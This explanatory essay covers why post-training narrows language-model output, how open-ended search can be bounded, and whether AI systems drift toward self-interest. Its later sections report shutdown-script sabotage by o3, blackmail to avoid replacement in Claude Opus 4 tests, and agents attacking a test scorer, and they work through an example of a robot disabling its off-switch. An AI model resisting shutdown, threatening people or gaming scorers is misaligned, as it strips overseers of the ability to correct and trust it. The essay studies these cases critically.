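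Researchers disagree about how much the type of penalty matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has relied too heavily on this version of KL and neglected other measures of distance that could prevent the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried the penalty with the two models swapped, which many researchers expect to preserve variety, and found that variety could still collapse. They think the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more. Removing the penalty is risky. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening it can help a model find a correct answer somewhere in many attempts, but often makes training unstable and leads the model to exploit faults in the reward more or become less accurate on a single attempt.

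GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good, and the program uses the most probable good answer, z, as an anchor. Each good answer y then receives

adjusted reward(y) = R(z) + β × [log reference(z) − log reference(y)]

while the others keep their original reward. In the example with two correct answers, the rarer one gets an extra 0.02 × log 15, or about 0.05. That exactly cancels its disadvantage, so both answers end up equally probable.

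With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained a small chat model to answer creative questions. The better version of their method gave 4.62 different kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard methods, and a separate evaluator scored its answers higher. But by another measure, its answers were no further apart in meaning. The method also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so a developer who sets the threshold too low will get mediocre answers as often as excellent ones.

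### Variety and quality in the same model

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between diversity and quality in Llama-3-8B. They gave its base and aligned versions open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected ten answers to each. They measured diversity with a program that grouped answers with the same meaning and counted the groups. If six answers recommended Yellowstone for a holiday and the other four each named a different place, the count would be five. The base model averaged 8.13 groups, 3.15 times the aligned model's average of 2.58.

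A second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scored the quality of the answers. The base model's answers averaged 1.28 and the aligned model's averaged 7.62, which is 5.95 times as high. That ratio is less informative than it looks, because such scores have no natural zero. The measure also probably favours the aligned model, since post-training aims at similar preferences. Still, the gap is large, and it raises a problem for the diversity count. Some of the base model's ten answers may differ from one another because they are wrong or ignore the request, and that kind of variety has no value.

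### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among good ones. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Post-training usually began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning with rewards for correct results. RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

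| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | –62% | –4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | –38% | –23% | –5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | –7% | 93% |

The Think models reason at length before answering, and they learned to do so from examples that just two other models had written. The developers made the first Instruct model by fine-tuning the already fine-tuned Think model again on examples from more varied sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. The number of sources therefore seems to matter, though retraining a collapsed model may itself have had some effect.

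Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so the reward formula can't fully explain it. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety even though its training had no KL penalty. The formula describes where training would end if it reached the best possible result, and RL-Zero probably stopped well short of that. Its versions got only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems right, while the finished Think model got 93 per cent.

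The researchers then compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss of variety remained after they excluded wrong answers, so post-training had mostly removed mistakes. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57 to 64 per cent of the loss on mathematics and 83 per cent on instructions with checkable rules.

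Such narrowing makes repeated attempts less useful. In one comparison, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49 per cent of the algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. A search such as AlphaEvolve's could face a similar problem, because it depends on a language model to propose different changes.

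Stories showed the sharpest conflict between variety and quality. The base model's 16 stories on a prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But a language model acting as judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half its comparisons. The Think model's wording became more varied even as its stories grew more alike in meaning, so a reader might not notice the sameness without seeing several stories side by side.

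### Preferences that begin in the base model

Post-training may strengthen preferences that a model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, having found that answers to 100 open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. In the study of random numbers, which West also co-wrote, the base model chose 7 most often before any post-training.

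To find out what fine-tuning adds, the researchers trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the examples used the five topics the researchers later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

Fortier and colleagues then added one example for each topic. When the example used an image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the model's metaphors. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers. But five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor for time were enough to teach it to the model, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can reveal or amplify such preferences but not introduce them is too strong.

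Base models also converged without further training when the prompt made them sound like assistants. A base model asked only to complete "time is a" produced images as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the request, Llama's base model chose a river 87 per cent of the time, and Olmo 3's chose a thief 85 per cent of the time.

This complicates the comparison between varied base models and repetitive aligned ones, because the same base model can be varied or repetitive depending on the prompt. It also fits the reward formula, which multiplies the original probabilities, so an answer that was more likely than equally good alternatives stays more likely. But Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors on five topics, with very little fine-tuning data, so their results don't rule out the benefit that Karouzos and colleagues found with about two million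 fine-tuning examples from more sources.

### Getting variety back

Wang and colleagues combine the base and aligned versions of a model. Before each token, their program checks how certain the base model is about what comes next. If the base model is uncertain, meaning that several continuations are plausible, it supplies the token. Otherwise the aligned model does. In some variants of the method, the aligned model also supplies punctuation or small words such as "and". In a holiday recommendation, for example, the base model might supply the destination and the aligned model most of the words around it. Users can get more variety or more quality by adjusting the certainty threshold for switching between the models.

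The best version improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3 per cent over the strongest alternative that required no retraining. The method's main drawback is that it requires running two models, and developers don't always release the base version. The gain may also depend on the task. When another group tried the method on stories, Qwen2.5's stories became more varied in meaning than those of the aligned model alone, but Llama 3.1's became less varied.

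In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) developed a way to get a similar effect from a single model. They generated 12,000 pieces of writing with Wang and colleagues' method, marked the passages that came from the base model, and trained aligned models on the marked text. Each model learned to insert the markers itself and write more freely between them. People judged the resulting stories more creative than those from the original aligned models in 70.3 per cent of comparisons.

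In all five models that Sahu and colleagues tested, the method lowered the stories' scores for coherence and relevance to the prompt, although the paper says it doesn't sacrifice quality. With Llama 3.1, for instance, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. A separate model trained to judge writing rated the stories higher in four of the five cases, so they may have become better written while following the request less closely.

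A user can get more varied output without retraining the model by asking for five answers at once, with an estimated probability for each, and choosing among them at random. If a model always tells the same joke about coffee, that joke is its most probable single reply, but its most probable list of five jokes contains several different ones. In one simulated conversation about charity, a model prompted this way played somebody who considered giving ten cents, then kept the full two dollars because they were short of money for groceries.

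All the models West and Potts tested came closer to an even spread when they gave ten numbers at a time instead of one. But the aligned models usually avoided repeating a number, whereas a random list of ten would typically contain about three repeats. Asking for a list can therefore produce variety without making each answer an independent choice. If the model also states a probability for each answer, it generates those probabilities as text, so they needn't match its actual chances of giving those answers.

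Developers can also reward variety during training, although this gives a model an incentive to differ in useless ways. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the examples of switching languages, padding the text and giving irrelevant answers. Its method rewards diversity only when an answer passes a quality threshold. The threshold depends on how well an unchanged copy of the model does on the same prompt. Lehman and Stanley needed a similar rule when their robots wandered outside the maze.

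More varied answers are not necessarily more creative, because creative answers also have to be effective. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* proposes a way of choosing tokens that steers a model away from its most common ideas. It points out that although creativity requires diversity, a model can produce diverse answers without much creativity.

### Variety and the wish to win

These methods change how a model spreads probability over possible answers, without adding or removing a wish to win. In the poster example, the second slogan almost disappeared because the evaluator scored it 0.1 lower, and the calculation would be the same whether or not the model cared about beating anyone. The adjusted reward brings back a rare answer by changing a number in the same formula.

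Hide-and-seek makes the difference clearer because it has a winner. Meta's aligned model lost more often than the base model because it chose the same places too often, and a program could predict them. Its losses are no evidence that it wanted to win less. If it could pick its hiding place with an ordinary random-number generator, it would play almost perfectly with the same motives as before, if it had any. Post-training might also change a model's goals, but we can't determine this by counting its different answers.

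### Whether safety requires sameness

Safe behaviour requires some narrowing. If a developer wants a model to stop explaining how to make a poison, reward training can make those explanations very rare by giving them a low score. It is much less clear why the same model should always compare time to a river, since we can predict that it won't help a poisoner without being able to predict its metaphors.

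Training can make outputs more alike even where safety is not at stake, which suggests that the training method, not the pursuit of safety, causes at least part of the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found this narrowing in a choice between 1 and 2, where neither answer is safer. Liu, Huang and colleagues report in *DiverseGRPO* that image models also produce increasingly similar pictures late in reward training. They attribute this partly to a reward that scores each picture separately, which pushes the model towards a few types of picture that score well.

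The adjusted reward is further evidence, because it kept both correct numbers in use without making the model less accurate. In principle, it could also spread probability across all acceptable answers while keeping harmful ones below the threshold and therefore rare. But correctness in a toy task is a poor proxy for safety. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use different methods to train models that refuse dangerous requests equally reliably, then compare how varied their answers to harmless requests are.

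Some remedies for narrow output could make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues warn that training for diversity can weaken safety and helpfulness, and their own method takes some of its words from a model that has had no safety training. West and Potts suggest that being predictable in games might be good for safety, since unpredictable strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations. A developer might reasonably want a model that writes surprising poems but negotiates predictably.

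*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a narrow default from a loss of steerability, the ability to adopt another perspective on request. If a chatbot suggests a recipe with meat to a user who hasn't mentioned her diet, that is a default. If it still suggests meat after she says she is vegan, it has also lost some steerability.

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the interests of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, usually because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. They seldom identified the right answer but failed to choose it.

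Further training on recognising the two views, without any instruction to adopt either, restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. In this experiment, the model could keep a strong default without losing the alternatives. The original training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims, so the same method may not work as well there.

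## Keeping open-ended search within bounds

A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for poisons knows roughly what it must not write. Someone running an open-ended search knows much less about what to forbid, because the search is meant to produce things nobody has thought of yet. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe without stopping it from being creative. They leave the question open and make few confident recommendations.

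### Choosing conditions instead of a product

An engineer who wants a lighter bridge can score designs by weight and strength. The designer of an open-ended search works less directly, by choosing the environment and the rules for which candidates survive. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this job to regulating an economy or allocating research funds. For example, a regulator can make it cheaper to start a company but can't say which companies will exist in twenty years.

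The products of open-ended search are hard to predict partly because they change the conditions for later ones. In Tierra, for example, parasites gave an advantage to programs that could resist them. A small change in the initial rules could therefore have large effects much later.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists work on whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and limits what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make slow progress, while scientists in the free one might publish a recipe for a biological weapon along the way. We can't tell from this comparison where between these extremes the best arrangement lies.

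Experiments could at least measure how predictable a search is. The paper suggests letting a search run for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random numbers and seeing how far apart they drift. It also suggests training a second program to choose the rules of a search, and testing whether that program can steer the search towards a stated result.

Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments hint at what the first kind of test might show. Separate runs converged somewhat in behaviour but not in code, so the broad results of a search may be easier to predict than the details, though a richer world than Core War may allow many more ways to succeed.

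People have had mixed results in controlling living things. They bred wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But so-called killer bees came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads people released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were supposed to solve. The fox breeders chose which animals would reproduce, which nobody did for the toads.

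### Output that is both novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by its effect on an observer. A system is open-ended for an observer if its output stays novel and the observer can keep learning from it. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error when it has seen the first t products and tries to predict product number T. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T,

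error(t, T′) > error(t, T) for some T′ later than T

and learnable if, for every t < t′ < T,

error(t′, T) < error(t, T)

Suppose the observer's error for the Tth product, after seeing t products, is always T − t. After 10 products, the error is 10 for the 20th product and 20 for the 30th, so there is always a more surprising product to come. After 15, the error for the 20th falls to 5 because the earlier products help explain it.

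The noisy TV, which can hold a curious program's attention forever, fails this test because its later frames are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the TV to unrelated channels, the observer may keep seeing something new, but the old channels don't help it predict the next one.

A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien who already knew all about flight would find nothing new in them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learnable.

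"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. AlphaGo meets this definition for human players, who learned from its moves but still couldn't keep up with it. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, also produces novelty, but this starts to level off after about a month of training. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended by this definition, because an observer who could model the whole collection would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output.

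If a system's products become too complicated for people to understand, people can't supervise it. They also can't learn from it, so by this definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard human understanding as a minimum requirement for a system worth building, and want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together. They admit that how to steer such a system without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

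Learnable output can still be dangerous. For example, a chemist might learn a lot from a series of increasingly effective poisons. The definition does ensure that somebody could understand what the system is doing, which helps with supervision.

### How much the definition implies about safety

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Because the novelty condition guarantees a continuing supply of products that are harder to predict, they regard unpredictability as an inherent part of open-endedness that engineers could not remove. Safety checks therefore go out of date. If a laboratory accepts products with an expected harm below some limit, the first thousand may pass and a later one may exceed the limit, even though nothing was wrong with the original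 check.

This is a good argument against testing an open-ended system once and then leaving it alone. It is a weaker argument that people can't supervise one at all, because the novelty condition describes an observer who stopped learning at time t. Under the learnability condition, a supervisor who keeps studying the system's products gets better at predicting them. Harm also isn't part of the definition. A program that composes tunes might surprise us indefinitely without hurting anybody. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment.

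They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. The example shows that a system can grow faster than anyone secures it, but not that every gain in speed and novelty must reduce safety. A better simulator, for instance, might let researchers test more designs, including more unusual ones, with less risk.

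The two papers' recommendations differ less than their titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues want developers to deal with the risks before deployment, or at one point before "further development", but they also say they don't want to constrain development broadly. Hughes and colleagues call several of the same problems "minimum specifications". The two groups mainly disagree about whether safety work can keep up with the systems as people build them.

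A deeper disagreement is over whether agents should be allowed to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Sheth and colleagues treat the difference between what evolution selected for and what people want as a standard example of misalignment. Ecoffet and colleagues think people are better for that difference, and suggest that it may sometimes be desirable for artificial agents to go beyond their incentives too. The difference can be good or bad depending on what the agents come to want, which could include power or survival for themselves.

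### Selection that favours whatever persists

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems could become selfish without anyone designing them to be. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because companies adapt them for different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy the ones that do best.

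A trait can spread through a population of agents even if it gives them only a small advantage. Suppose one agent in a thousand stores its users' files in a way that makes it awkward to remove, and so leaves 5 per cent more copies per round than the others. Its descendants make up about 12 per cent of all agents after 100 rounds and about 95 per cent after 200. This can happen without anyone noticing that the agent is hard to remove, let alone choosing it for that reason.

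Hendrycks expects commercial competition to favour similar traits. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may make more money and attract more imitators.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense. He says this needs no selfish intent, and compares it to a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. By that definition, a popular dishwashing machine could be selfish if it put kitchen workers out of a job. So even if selection favours selfish behaviour, it doesn't follow that the systems have self-interested motives. They might acquire such motives, as animals did, if wanting to survive helped them survive.

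Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that much depends on who controls reproduction. The arithmetic in the example above would be the same if buyers made 5 per cent more copies of the most obedient agents. Dog breeders have selected for docility for thousands of years, and even intense competition among breeders doesn't produce fierce dogs unless somebody wants them. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development also differs from natural selection because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems, redesign whole parts at once and have some idea of what a change will do.

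They do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that makes nearly the same distinction, between breeding, where people control reproduction, and open environments, where nobody does. The three warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous well before it is as intelligent as people. Boudry thinks we are further from that situation than they suggest.

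The comparison with breeding is persuasive as long as the breeder can see the trait that matters, so people can domesticate an AI system only as far as they can check the traits they are selecting for. It is much harder to tell whether a sales agent is honest than whether a dog bites, and Hendrycks notes that a product can also spread by merely appearing useful. In El and Zou's experiments, customers who couldn't check a claim often chose the pitch with the invented one.

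### Self-preservation as a means to another goal

An agent might also protect itself without having been shaped by selection. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteract this tendency. Omohundro's best-known example, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so if chess is its goal, it should try to stay on.

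Suppose the robot values every future win equally and expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running. There is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before the next game. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won 5 games. The robot can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 100 − 5 = 95 if it disables it, so its only goal gives it a reason to disable the switch.

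By the same logic, the system has a reason to gather energy, computing power and money, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro adds that it would not automatically care whom it hurt to get them.

The conclusion depends on the goal. If the robot's goal were only to find the best move in the current position, it would have no future wins to lose and little reason to avoid the switch. The robot with the longer-term goal should accept if its owner offered to replace it with a program that would win 200 games because, unlike an animal that fears death, it values its survival only as a means to winning.

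*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents might not seek power even if it could help them achieve many different goals. For example, speaking fluent Mandarin would help most people with something, but few people who don't speak it set out to learn it, because learning it takes years that they could spend more directly on what they want. The result of the robot's calculation would also change if disabling the switch took as long as 25 wins.

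Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its final goal. For example, a laboratory would give an agent more power than a large computer if the agent wanted to make a vaccine, but less if it wanted to prove theorems. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

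Omohundro argues that self-interest comes from having a goal and being able to plan. A creative agent might become self-interested as a side effect, but the chess robot in his example doesn't need to care about survival to find a brilliant move.

### Tests on models

In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 often disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was working on maths problems. It sometimes did this even when told to allow the shutdown. This looks very much like the behaviour of Omohundro's robot. But the resistance disappeared when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told models clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, so the models may have been trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions. Palisade later clarified its instructions and reported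 that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes interfered with the shutdown, so the ambiguity may not explain all of the resistance.

The same year, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by having it manage email for a fictional company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

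This difference is hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply continue a familiar plot. It may also behave better than usual when a scenario looks like a test. If so, a reassuring result would be no more reliable than an alarming one. The experimenters also did not randomise whether the model treated the situation as real, so whatever made it write that the situation was real could also have made blackmail more likely. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

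Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems but raise others. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails and couldn't be stopped remotely. This happened because the agent's working memory had filled up and the software had discarded an earlier instruction to ask before doing anything, though it could be mistaken for an agent defending its freedom to act. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is closer to gaming a score than to protecting themselves.

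### Surprise without self-interest

Harmless systems can surprise their designers just as much. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the collection that includes GenProg's empty list, also describes a simulated six-legged robot. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues wanted it to have many ways of walking, so that it could switch if a leg broke. They used MAP-Elites and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

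One cell of the map was for walking with no foot touching the ground. The researchers expected it to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The robot gained nothing for itself by walking on its elbows. It was no harder to switch off, and the program didn't reward survival. A safety check for self-preservation alone would not have flagged this behavior, but requiring the robot to stay upright would have prevented the discovery. Developers therefore have two separate problems: preventing agents from acquiring dangerous goals, and dealing with unexpected results from systems that have no such goals.

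### Five ways to set limits

Designers can limit an open-ended system in several places. Each limit makes something more predictable and gives up some creative capacity in return.

| Design | What it fixes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed problem and test | the question and what counts as an answer | better questions, and good results that the test can't score |
| Human selection | who decides what the search keeps | speed, and ideas that people can't judge |
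| Niches declared off limits | which kinds of result the search may explore | anything useful in those niches or reachable only through them |
| Generators kept apart from systems that act | who may carry out a proposal | quick learning from the system's own experiments |
| Systems that only explain and predict | the system's role, which is to answer questions | starting and pursuing projects of its own |

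These limits apply, for example, to the design of a solid electrolyte, the layer that lets lithium ions pass between the two ends of a battery. Chemists want one that conducts ions quickly, lasts for years and is safe to handle.

With a fixed problem and test, a program would propose materials and a simulator would score how well each conducts ions. AlphaEvolve works roughly this way, and such a search could find a better conductor than any chemist would have thought of. It would not identify a poor conductor that might make an excellent gas sensor, because it has no score for gas sensors. The score may also leave out something important. Some of the best conductors known contain sulphur, and many of these release hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, in moist air. A search that scored only conductivity could easily select one.

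The chemists could instead use a MAP-Elites search with some niches off limits. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing this kind of control by requiring a search to find very good solutions in the permitted niches without ever discovering a high-scoring one in a forbidden niche. Forbidding every material that contains sulphur would avoid the gas but exclude many of the best conductors. The search might also miss some sulphur-free materials, because the good designs in Mouret and Clune's maps often descended from very different ones.

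A narrower ban would cover only materials that release too much gas, but then the program has to predict which ones do before anyone makes them. Suppose it considers a million candidates, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If the predictor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest, 10 dangerous materials get through and the search loses 49,950 harmless ones. Predictions are also likely to be least reliable for the most unusual materials, which an open-ended search is supposed to find.

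Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If each newly tested material joins the safe set, the search can still get far from where it started by taking small steps. But it can't reach even very good materials if all the intermediate ones are dangerous.

Human selection relies on people's judgement instead of a written rule. It works well for pictures because people can judge them in a second. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. He wasn't trying to make a car, and a program selecting for resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face. But making and testing a battery material may take weeks, so people can select only a tiny fraction of what a program could propose.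 Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training models of human preferences to do more of the selecting, which would save time, but any faults in those models would affect what they select.

Other designs limit what the generator can do with its ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from separate services with bounded tasks. One system would generate designs, others would look for faults in them, and people would decide which to carry out. The generator's task would end when it returned its designs, so it would have no long-term project that a shutdown could interrupt. Its designs could still be as strange as those of any other generator.

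The drawback is that the generator can't try something, see what happens and immediately try something else. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will tend to outperform tools for roughly this reason, since they can choose what to try and what to learn from. If he is right, companies in a hurry will be tempted to let the generator run the experiments too. Hendrycks worries about this kind of pressure, which comes from the companies' competitive motives, whether or not the system has any.

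Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability instead of a single confident answer. For the battery, it might produce several theories about why ions move quickly through some crystals. It could then estimate how likely a proposed material was to conduct well or release gas, and identify an experiment for which the theories predict different results.

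A system like this could be creative in a way that the conductivity score doesn't allow, because a new theory of how ions move might show chemists a class of materials they had never considered. That would be close to Boden's transformational creativity. But people would still have to ask the question, run the experiment and decide whether a better battery was worth having.

The proposal's main weakness is that someone could turn the system into an agent. A user could ask which action would most probably lead to a profitable battery, have another program carry it out, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues had not built the full system when they published the proposal, so nobody knew whether it would explain and predict as well as they hoped.
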